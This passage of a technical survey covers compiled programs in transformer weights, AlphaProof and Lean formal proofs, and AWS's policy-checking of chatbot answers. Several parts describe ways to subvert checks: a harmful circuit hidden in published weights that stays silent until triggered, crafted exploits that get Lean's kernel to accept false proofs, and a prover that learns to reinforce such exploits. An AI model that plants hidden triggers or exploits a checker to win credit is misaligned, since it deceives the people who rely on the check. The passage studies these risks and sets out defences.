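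Nobody outside Percepta could check that condition from the article, because Tzamos published no code or weights with it. He also gave no benchmark against an ordinary interpreter. It is unclear whether the weights were trained or compiled, since Tzamos writes that the prototype "learns an interpreter" but also mentions "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights". According to PulseAugur's automated summary, *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights*, Percepta later published a post on turning programs into weights, which may have filled some of these gaps.

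A small independent rebuild supports the basic idea. @austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a post written by an AI system working under a software architect, describes a transformer with 12 instructions and 964 weights set by construction. Its traces matched those of a reference interpreter on every test program, and the faster search gave a 35-fold speed-up with 50,000 stored entries. The same kind of network did much worse when trained from examples. It learned to find both numbers on the stack but had trouble adding them, and at best 39 of 50 traces were perfect.

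### Adding a calculator to existing language models

Percepta's network runs programs but doesn't hold conversations. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) adds arithmetic circuits to two conversational language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Each model keeps 2,560 numbers per token. The method adds 1,140 more in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen, and sets the weights that connect the new numbers by formula, without training examples. The circuits detect expressions such as "999+1=", compute the answer, and make the model output the right digits before it continues normally.

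These models rescale their numbers in every layer, by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold, so Sah's circuit carries a reference value of 1 beside each number. If rescaling turns 7 and 1 into 0.7 and 0.1, their ratio is still 7. The layers can't divide directly, so the circuit approximates the ratio by adding the outputs of many units that work at different scales, then uses threshold decisions to round the result to a whole number.

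On 1,200 sums, differences and products of numbers with up to six digits, the circuits supplied the right digits 99.17% of the time in Granite and 100% in Qwen. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 examples gave 42.2% and 61.7% on a different measure, the accuracy of the answer the whole model writes. The table uses this second measure throughout.

| Version | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
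| Original model | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 12,800 examples | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| With the compiled circuit | 96.7% | 99.7% |

The fine-tuned Qwen was a weak baseline because fine-tuning had made it worse. Granite also loses some accuracy when its circuit returns control to the language model, which sometimes adds a decimal point and more digits to a correct whole number. When Sah counted those answers as wrong, Granite scored 90.75%.

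The circuits hardly changed performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Granite went from 73.2% to 74.2% and Qwen from 75.6% to 76.4%. Either most of the errors come from setting up the calculation, or the models seldom write the calculation in a form that the circuit can detect. The circuit is designed to ignore anything unusual, including chains of operations and amounts with a dollar sign.

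### Why the number format decides whether the answer is exact

Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can represent every whole number up to 256 but not 257, which it rounds to 256. The 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216.

Sah's circuit rounds its approximate values to the nearest whole number, so a carry is certain to be right only if the total error stays below 0.5. For values up to 81, Sah proves that the error in 32-bit arithmetic is less than 0.15. In bfloat16, the worst-case error is 1.43, and the guarantee fails for values above 28. Actual errors are usually much smaller, which is why Granite made only ten mistakes in 1,200 problems with the circuit in bfloat16. It made none with the circuit in 32-bit arithmetic. Qwen's circuit, which splits the result into four-bit pieces, got every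 test problem right even in bfloat16, but this doesn't prove that it always will.

Only the circuit needs the higher precision. The rest of the model worked with weights compressed to 4 bits, but compressing the circuit's weights the same way destroyed it. Compiler settings that speed up arithmetic by relaxing its rules can also break the circuit. Anyone claiming that a compiled network is exact therefore has to specify the number format and the software used to run the network.

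The same limits apply to Percepta's memory keys, which contain the square of the address. Above address 4,096 the squares exceed 16,777,216, and 32-bit rounding can erase the difference of 1 that separates the right address from its neighbours. In bfloat16 this happens above address 16. A 64-bit format would allow tens of millions of addresses, but Tzamos doesn't say which format Percepta uses.

Turkcan's *Loom* prevents small errors from accumulating. It represents every bit as −1 or 1, and the last of its eight layers resets any value within 0.1 of −1 or 1 to exactly that number. Turkcan tested the subtraction layer, which all 22 instructions share, on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs.

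### A language model compiled into another

In *LM²* (2026), Chawla and Dhiman compiled a trained network into a larger model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The network is a small story generator that writes one character at a time, and they trained it so that all its sums use whole numbers in a limited range. Each of its three hidden layers then fits into one feed-forward stage of the larger model and stays exact in bfloat16.

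An earlier system, QwenPU, compiled a processor into a Qwen model and ran another small story generator on it as a program. QwenPU needed about 25,000 tokens of the larger model for each character of the story, while LM² needs one. But LM²'s generator is worse, needing 1.145 bits per character to encode unseen stories, compared with 0.894 for QwenPU's. The combined model also takes up 18.1 gigabytes, although the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B alone need less than two.

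In tests of 300 text characters, the compiled generator produced the same text as its stand-alone version. The stories still become inconsistent about their characters within a few sentences. Running the program exactly can't fix this, because the program itself was learned in training.

### Compared with an ordinary interpreter

Sah also tested the obvious alternative, a short Python routine that recognises the calculation and works out the answer. It scored 100% and needed no changes to the model. The compiled circuits, even in their most compact form at bfloat16 precision, raised memory use from 6.8 to 7.9 gibibytes for Granite and from 7.9 to 10.7 for Qwen. The interpreter is also faster, since an ordinary processor executes billions of instructions per second, while Percepta's system writes tens of thousands of tokens.

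Tzamos argues that calling a tool is opaque because control passes to the tool and only an answer comes back, while a compiled interpreter writes every step into the trace. But an ordinary interpreter can also log its steps and return the log to the model. A better argument is that a model executing a program token by token could, in principle, stop partway and change its plan, though Tzamos reports no experiment that tests this.

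Whether language models can calculate exactly depends heavily on whether they write out their working, although he presents them as unable to do it without help. Willison (2026), in *64 posts tagged “qwen”*, gave Qwen 3.8 27B sums of numbers with up to 13 digits. It got 23.57% right when it had to answer immediately and 167 of 169 right when it could reason first. For stronger models, which rarely get typed sums wrong, compilation mainly adds a guarantee of correctness, which an ordinary interpreter also offers.

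Sah suggests using compiled circuits where running outside code is forbidden or creates a security risk, such as on isolated computers. A single file of weights would then contain everything. Sah also describes the risk that someone could hide a harmful circuit in a published model. Ordinary tests of the model's behaviour would be unlikely to find it, because a compiled circuit can contribute exactly zero until its trigger appears. Sah's own circuits did not activate on any of 11,134 inputs outside their scope. Sah recommends comparing the dimensions of the weights with the official ones, scanning for unusual patterns, and checking the file's cryptographic fingerprint.

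Weights written as a program tend to look different from trained ones. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) examines networks that language models wrote number by number to play the video game Breakout. OpenAI's Astra set only 4% of the weights in its network, with a typical size of 10, while a network trained by reinforcement learning used nearly all its weights, with a typical size of 0.08. Other models could translate Astra's network back into Python when given its weights and the rules of the game. One translation, by GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the network in every game state. Astra's network can therefore be inspected in a way that most trained networks can't, though a person who wants readable code could also ask for Python directly.

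### Gradients through compiled code

The remaining argument for compilation is that training can send gradients through the compiled weights. But DeepProbLog also gets gradients from a logic program, and surrogate methods get them from a solver, so the @austegard.com post is wrong to call compiled weights "the only game in town" for this purpose.

A gradient also has to contain useful information. If the query in Percepta's lookup changes from 3 to 3.1, the highest score is still at address 3 and the head returns the same value. The gradient is therefore zero, as it was for the adder that receives a definite digit. A softmax would produce a nonzero gradient, but only by mixing in the values at addresses 2 and 4, which makes the lookup inexact.

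*Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this conflict for a restricted kind of program. Its language, Cajal, represents "true" as (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1), and requires programs to use each variable exactly once. Every program then becomes a matrix multiplication, which is exact for definite inputs and also works for values in between. One task is to return an image unchanged if it shows a 1 and otherwise turn it into a 1. The if-then rule is compiled, while one network learns to recognise a 1 and another learns to draw one. If the recogniser outputs (0.7, 0.3), the rule returns 70% of the original image plus 30% of the redrawn one, so the error can be used to improve both networks. The paper reports that networks connected to compiled code learned faster and from less data.

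### Physics equations with unknown constants

Gradients are most useful when the program is a smooth formula. *The Neural Compiler* (Sheneman, 2026) compiles such formulas into modules for PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks. These modules don't run inside a transformer, but they show how exact code and learned parts can work together. The equation stays fixed during training, which either adjusts unknown constants in it or teaches a small network to supply a missing term. For a pendulum, for example, the compiled part computes the effect of gravity and the network learns the rest, such as friction.

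A program can encode Hooke's law, F = −kx, with the spring constant k unknown. If x is 3, the measured force is −6 and the current guess for k is 1, the program predicts −3, an error of 3. The slope of the squared error with respect to k is 2 × 3 × (−3) = −18, so training raises k towards the correct value of 2.

Sheneman tested 15 physics equations on noisy data, and training recovered the constants to within 1% for 13 of them. An ordinary network with about 12,700 weights fitted most of the training range reasonably well but usually failed badly on inputs from a range five times as large. In a separate test on heat flow, a network given the equation only as a training penalty got the constant wrong by 93%, while the compiled version had almost no error. Sheneman acknowledges that careful tuning might have improved the penalty method.

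The same equations written by hand in PyTorch gave identical results, so the accuracy comes from knowing the equation, not from the compiler. The compiler saves the work of coding each equation and connecting several of them. The two failures show that training can miss the correct value even with an exact gradient. For an oscillating spring, many wrong frequencies fit the data better than slightly different ones do, so training got stuck with errors above 95%. For the Lorentz factor from relativity, the gradients were too small, and the constant was still off by about 20% at the end of training.

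## Learned proof search with a formal checker: AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind (2024), uses a neural network to propose proof steps and a separate program to reject the wrong ones. The proposed steps can often be wrong, so the network doesn't need an exact part, such as a program compiled into its weights. This design suits mathematics because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The checker is Lean, a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step.

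### A proof with one wrong step

The theorem below is that if two statements P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. The symbol ∧ means "and", and h is the name of the assumption.

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  exact h.left
```

The last two lines are an attempted proof. The first, `constructor`, is valid and splits the goal "Q and P" into two goals, Q and then P. The second, `exact h.left`, uses the left half of h as a proof of the current goal. That half proves P, but the current goal is Q, so Lean rejects the line. Changing it to `exact h.right` proves Q, and adding a third line, `exact h.left`, then proves P.

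Commands such as `constructor` are tactics, small programs that build a proof piece by piece. The result is a proof term, a data structure that contains the whole argument. Here it is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean treats each statement as a type, much as "number" and "text" are types in other languages, and a proof of the statement as a value of that type, so checking a proof means checking that a value has the right type. Lean's kernel, a small part of the system, does this for every finished proof. If the kernel works correctly, it rejects any wrong proof, even if a tactic has bugs or a neural network picked it at random.

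### Training on 80 million statements

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof's network as a transformer with 3 billion weights. The network takes the current assumptions and goals as input and produces a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how many steps the proof still needs. It first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs.

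The rest of AlphaProof's skill came from practice. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, mastered Go and chess by playing against itself, starting every game of each from the same position. A theorem prover needs a new starting position for every proof, and people had formalized far too few problems, so Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model translated about 1 million problems in many different ways each, producing some 80 million formal statements.

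Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right overall but only a third of the problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. These errors matter little for training, because AlphaProof can still try to prove a mistranslated statement, or disprove it by proving its negation, and Lean can check either proof.

During the main training, software repeatedly picked a statement and chose at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it. It more often picked new statements and those that AlphaProof had solved on only some attempts. After a success, the network trained on the tactics in the checked proof and on the number of steps remaining at each point. The software discarded failed attempts. This reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, which is 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.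 Translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU-days.

### Choosing the next tactic

AlphaProof searches a tree in which each branch is a tactic and each node is the state that Lean reports after running it. At every node, the search follows the tactic with the highest score. Leaving out a setting that adjusts the network's probabilities, the score is

score(a) = γ^(d(a) − 1) + c · π(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

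Here d(a) is the estimated number of steps to finish the proof if it starts with tactic a, and γ is a number below 1, so shorter proofs score higher. The network assigns probability π(a) to tactic a. The search has tried this tactic n(a) times out of N tries at this node, and c controls how strongly the search favours tactics it has tried less. The table shows two tactics with made-up numbers, using γ = 0.9 and c = 1.

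| Tactic | Probability | Tries | Estimated steps | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 8 | 6 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 1.03 |

The network initially ranked A above B, but the search tries B next, partly because B seems to lead to a shorter proof and partly because the search has hardly explored it.

A tactic like `constructor` creates several goals, and a proof must prove all of them. AlphaProof counts only the longest branch, so two goals that need 2 and 7 steps count as 7 steps, not 9. This rewards tactics that split a problem into parts of similar difficulty. The search also prioritizes the goal that looks hardest, because any work on the easier ones is wasted if that goal is unprovable.

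### Practising on variants of a hard problem

When the search fails, AlphaProof can train further on the problem itself. A Gemini model writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps, and software adds others by altering the assumptions or the goal. The best variants serve as starting points for more, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof then repeats its usual training on this collection. The original problem provides no successes to learn from until AlphaProof solves it, but some of the easier variants do.

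Hubert and colleagues tested the system on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for school students, and 189 from the Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. The IMO set had no geometry problems.

| Computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
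| Variants, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Variants, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row used a thousand times as much computing as the second and scored about 15 points higher on each set. Even then, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the IMO's combinatorics problems, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. Lean has checked the proof behind every solution in the table. When AlphaProof fails, it returns no proof, whereas a model that writes in English usually still returns an answer.

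### The 2024 Olympiad

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, bringing their combined score to 28 points out of 42. This was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold, and the first medal-level result by an AI system. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four solutions full marks.

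Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, while each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Human experts also translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems, one of which was so hard to formalize that the experts failed on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalized the three problems that AlphaProof solved.

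Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions with this property". For each of these problems, a Gemini model generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove each candidate with a short search. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the hardest.

AlphaGeometry 2 was necessary because Mathlib lacked much of the geometry that Olympiad problems use. It pairs a language model with a deduction engine, which uses fixed rules to derive facts from a diagram. When the engine cannot complete a proof, the language model suggests an extra point or line. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, the model could suggest a line from the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner. This line splits the triangle into mirror images,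 and the engine can then derive that the angles are equal. As in AlphaProof, a neural network proposes steps and a program ensures that the conclusion follows.

### Proofs in ordinary language

A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). The systems wrote their proofs in English, so nobody had to translate the problems into Lean, but human graders had to read the solutions.

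The contest stopped being a useful comparison in 2026, when models from the Chinese companies RedNote and Huawei got full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants managed, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The investor Deedy Das also gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and reported that all four scored the full 42 points. Axiom specializes in formal proofs, and its prover leads Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalization problems, with 264 solved.

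The two approaches have also begun to merge. Anthropic reports that its model Claude has formalized many of its recent results while still working out the proofs, and seems to use the unfinished formal proofs to test its own ideas. The choice between the approaches now depends mostly on who will check the result. A proof in English is shorter and can explain why a theorem is true, but finding its mistakes takes a competent and patient reader. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers needed two months to find a critical gap, and repairing it took about a year. Anthropic expects formal proofs to accompany readable ones but doesn't want the formal proofs to replace them.

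### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of it. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument. During the run, people's only mathematical input was an occasional instruction about which part to do next.

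Unlike AlphaProof, which used a network built for choosing tactics, Anthropic used a general-purpose model, and the difficulty was organizing the work. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, helped build. It keeps a graph of theorem statements, linked by the proofs that derive one from another. An agent can choose a statement that still needs a proof and work on it without knowing the rest of the project. This is safe because each proof may rely only on the statements it names, and Lean checks every link.

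The run used about six billion output tokens. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* also reports that the result contains no "sorry", the keyword Lean accepts in place of a missing proof.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he thinks the result shows a great deal about what formalization can now do but nothing about mathematics. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true.

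### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

The next large project, which did reveal something about mathematics, formalized the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the classification lists all of them in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

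Most of the mistakes found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing assumptions, but in 34 places the formal proof had to depart notably from the published one. The most serious case was the Unbalanced Group Theorem. John Walter's 1986 argument for it relied on a false claim, to which the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Axiom's system and two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, together proved a new result that fills the gap, so the theorem still holds. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, uses this alternative route.

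A separate project at Tsinghua University had already formalized four major theorems from the classification, in about 994,000 lines. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that the project uncovered wrong symbols and subscripts, and two classic works with conflicting definitions. Human readers tend to correct such slips without noticing, but a formal proof fails until someone fixes them.

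### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is small, but it can still have bugs. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. The August release notes from Lean (2026) list several more. OpenAI's internal models had helped to find one of these bugs and to write exploits for two.

One defence is to check important proofs with several independently written kernels. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a kernel written in Lean, so people can prove theorems about it, and Carneiro has proved parts of it correct. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the original kernel. Independent kernels help only if they don't share mistakes. One of the false proofs from August also got past nanoda, a kernel written in another language, though Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean would have caught it.

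Lean can also accept a false proof without a bug in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a proof of a few lines that exploits a function whose compiled code gives a different result from its definition, which creates a contradiction. Lean normally computes from the definition, but a user can set it to accept results from compiled code, which adds an axiom (an unproved assumption) to the proof. Listing the proof's axioms therefore exposes the trick. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and AlphaProof's final check rejects any proof that uses others.

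Triggering these bugs took deliberately crafted input, so a proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger one. The risk is greater for a system that learns from whatever Lean accepts, because training would reinforce a successful exploit as it would a valid proof. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) called such exploits rare so far but noted that some are very simple, such as adding inconsistent assumptions before a theorem.

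### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so Lean's reference manual gives its assurance only if that statement has the intended meaning.

It is easy to formalize a statement incorrectly. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. The identity a − b + b = a is therefore false when stated for natural numbers, since 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. A formalization can also make a statement too easy to prove. If the assumptions contradict each other, for instance that n is even and that n is 7, any conclusion follows.

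Hubert and colleagues found errors in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems in Lean, and corrected them before testing AlphaProof. Some statements could be disproved, so no prover could solve them. Others had contradictory assumptions, so a prover could get credit for them without doing any of the intended mathematics.

A more striking example is a claimed Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, discussed by Wieser, Coke and Olšák (2026). The mathematical question is whether solutions to these equations always stay smooth. Olšák posted a short Lean theorem stating that no problem of the formalized type has a smooth solution. This should be impossible to prove with a correct definition, because a fluid that starts at rest with no force acting on it stays at rest, which is a smooth solution. The definition apparently ruled out every solution,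 so we could learn nothing about real fluids from a proof based on it.

Testing a definition on cases with well-known answers is a good way to catch such errors, as Olšák's theorem also illustrates. Another way is to search for a proof that the statement is false or that its assumptions conflict. AlphaProof's translator ran quick searches of this kind on its own output. It also translated each problem several times and compared the versions.

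If an expert has also formalized the problem, a prover can try to show that the two formal statements are equivalent. Hubert and colleagues used this test to select training examples for the translator. But any two true statements are logically equivalent, so a strong prover could pass a bad translation by proving both. They used a version of AlphaProof with little computing time, which makes this less likely for hard problems. A stricter tool, comparator, requires the statement to be the same as a trusted reference. Anthropic used it to confirm that Claude had proved Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Lean's documentation, comparator also ensures that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it, but the reference statement still has to be right.

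A person has to read the final theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on, but the rest of the proof doesn't need the same scrutiny. If an agent misstates an intermediate theorem, it may waste a lot of work, but the error can't make the final theorem false, because Lean uses each intermediate theorem exactly as written. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the reader only has to check one line about whole numbers and powers. The classification of finite simple groups takes far more reading, because its statement depends on definitions of all the families and exceptions. If the definition of one family accidentally included every simple group, the theorem would be trivial, and Lean would accept the proof.

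## Checking a chatbot's answers against written policy

To trust a Lean proof, a reader has to check that one formal statement has the intended meaning. A company that uses a solver to check its chatbot's answers about refunds or parental leave has the same problem with every reply, because software first has to translate each question and answer into logic.

Since August 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has offered all its customers Automated Reasoning checks, a system that reports whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's written rules, contradicts them or does neither. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, explain how the system works and how it performed in tests.

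### Turning a document into rules

The first stage runs once per policy. Software splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. The software then joins the pieces and merges variables with similar descriptions. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

An and colleagues recommend, but don't require, that a person then review the result. Reviewers who can't read logic see each rule in a fixed English template, such as "if … then …". Other tools look for contradictory rules and unused variables, or use a solver to generate test cases. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the system also produces a "fidelity report", which links every rule to the sentences it came from.

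### Four answers about parental leave

Suppose the policy is "full-time staff with at least 12 months' service may take parental leave". It needs three variables: whether the employee works full-time, the number of months of service, and whether the employee is eligible. The system writes the rule like this:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (>= tenureMonths 12)) eligible)
```

The arrow means "if … then", and each operator comes before the things it applies to.

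When an employee asks a question, language models translate the question and the chatbot's answer into the same variables. Facts about the employee become premises, and the answer becomes a claim. An SMT solver, which handles numbers as well as true-or-false values, can then check whether any case that fits the rule and the premises makes the claim true, and whether any makes it false.

| Employee | Chatbot's answer | Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Result |
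|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | "Yes, you can take leave" | Yes | No | Valid |
| Full-time, 18 months | "No, you can't" | No | Yes | Invalid |
| Full-time, service not given | "Yes, you can take leave" | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |
| Full-time, 3 months | "Yes, you can take leave" | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |

In the first row, both conditions of the rule hold, so the employee must be eligible. The solver finds no case in which the claim is false, which proves the answer. The same reasoning contradicts the "no" in the second row.

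In the third row, the employee could be eligible with 12 months' service or ineligible with 3 months' service. The system returns one case of each. The chatbot can use them to work out what information is missing, then either ask for the length of service or change its answer to "yes, if you have worked here for at least 12 months".

The rule doesn't contradict the answer in the last row, though most people would call that answer wrong. The rule makes some employees eligible and leaves everyone else's status open. The result would be "Invalid" only if the policy also had a second rule, that only full-time staff with at least 12 months' service are eligible. English readers usually assume that "only". So did An and colleagues, whose instructions for a rival checker class an almost identical answer as invalid.

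Three research systems from 2023, now mainly of historical interest, established this approach, in which a language model translates and a solver reasons. LINC translated problems into first-order logic, passed them to a theorem prover, and took a majority vote over the results of several translations. Logic-LM worked with several kinds of logic and let the model correct its own translations. SatLM had the model write constraints for an SMT solver. All three translated the background rules again for every problem, whereas Amazon's system translates the policy once, so people can review the translation once and reuse it for many questions.

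### What 99% soundness leaves out

An and colleagues tested the system on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They made wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition or changing "yes" to "no". The test set had 377 correct answers and 186 that the system should not approve, including 14 for questions that the documents don't answer. They ran each item three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using translated policies that nobody had reviewed.

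They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. The system made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. But it confirmed only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, a recall of 14.9%.

Soundness can be high while recall is low because soundness falls only when the checker approves a wrong answer. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and even one that approved everything would score 67% on this dataset, or 95% for a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. If that chatbot gave 1,000 answers, the rates in the test imply that Amazon's system would approve about 142 of the 950 correct ones and one of the 50 wrong ones. Its soundness would be 99.9%, but the other 808 correct answers would need rewriting or a human check.

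AWS's launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The figure probably refers to something closer to soundness, though many readers would take it to mean that the system recognizes 99 of every 100 correct answers. In the technical paper, accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

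An and colleagues defend the trade-off because a bank's chatbot does harm if it wrongly promises a customer 0% interest, whereas an unconfirmed answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a member of staff.

### What agreement between translations costs

To catch translation errors, three language models independently translate each question and answer into formulas. A solver compares the formulas by meaning, so two can agree even if they look different. By default, all three translations must agree before the system gives a verdict.

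The table compares this strict method with three others from the same test. Precision is the share of approved answers that were correct.

| Method | Wrong approvals | Correct approvals | Soundness | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| Amazon, two of three agree | 14 | 191 | 99.2% | 16.9% | 93.2% |
| Amazon, all three agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 94.4% |
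| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 92.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

Requiring three translations to agree, instead of relying on one, prevented 17 wrong approvals but lost 148 correct ones, almost nine for each error avoided. Even with a single translation, 72% of correct answers went unconfirmed, so most of the low coverage has another cause, such as missing rules or variables.

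The comparison with the language-model judge is the least favorable to Amazon's system. The judge confirmed nearly four times as many correct answers, and about 7% of its approvals were wrong, compared with about 6% for Amazon's strictest setting, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the judge can't supply a proof. Amazon's system lists the rules that support each "Valid" result, and anyone can check the deduction with another theorem prover.

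A worked example in the paper shows how a judge can go wrong. A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies at the end. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers no. The ordinary senior price is $35.75 with tax. But visitors can also buy credit at 60 cents per dollar of value, though using it caps the discount at 25%. The price before tax then rises to $38.125, but $15 of that can be covered by credit bought for $9, which brings the total with tax to $35.34. Two Claude models from 2025 called the chatbot's answer valid, and one of them dismissed credits because of the smaller discount. The solver found the cheaper combination. Newer models may well find it too, and they would also make better translators.

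### Reviewing the rules and revising the answers

Human review improved the results in a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy. Before it, the system approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. After several hours of revision, it approved 20 of the correct answers, still fewer than half, and none of the wrong ones. The sample is too small to establish a reliable error rate, because a system that approved one wrong answer in ten would still approve none of 18 about 15% of the time. The people revising the policy also had access to about two-thirds of the tests.

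The review also found two conflicting rules, a flaw that a solver can detect. One rule denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while the other granted refunds to passengers whom the airline had refused to let board. A question about such a passenger triggered both rules, and the system returned "Impossible", its result for premises that are inconsistent with the rules.

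A language model can use the solver's feedback to rewrite some unconfirmed answers so that the system marks them "Valid". With reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of "Valid" answers from 9% to 46%. However, the model was rewriting the answers to satisfy the same system that graded them. On the ConditionalQA questions, where ten rounds raised the share from 10.5% to 23.6%, An and colleagues also had a panel of language-model judges assess the final answers. Judging by their figures, the panel rejected about four in ten of the answers that Amazon's system had approved. But the panel is strict, since it had also rejected two-thirds of the correct answers in the main test.

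Only Amazon seems to have published test results for the deployed service, and its altered version of ConditionalQA is not public. An outside paper, *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), repeats the 99% soundness figure and warns that businesses may find many valid answers rejected or held for review. An and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial errors may not resemble real chatbots' mistakes.

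### Errors a solver can't catch

If a language model translates "at least 12 months" as "more than 12 months", the rule still gives the correct result for an employee with 18 months' service. It fails only for someone with exactly 12 months, and the solver cannot detect the error because it works from the translated rule, not the English. The error is easy to miss because "more than 12" can be a correct translation, as it is in the sample rule in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, where the source policy uses that wording.

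*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), whose authors also mostly work at AWS, studies translations that get the expected verdict with the wrong meaning. The test set of 950 translations by language models contained 260 of these. The team measured how often each method ranks a faithful translation above an unfaithful one. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does the solver's verdict, since it is the same for both. Agreement among five samples scored 0.863, which is useful but far from perfect, because models can make the same mistake. A language model trained to spot mismatches reached 0.961, but fell to 0.642 on one unfamiliar style of problem.

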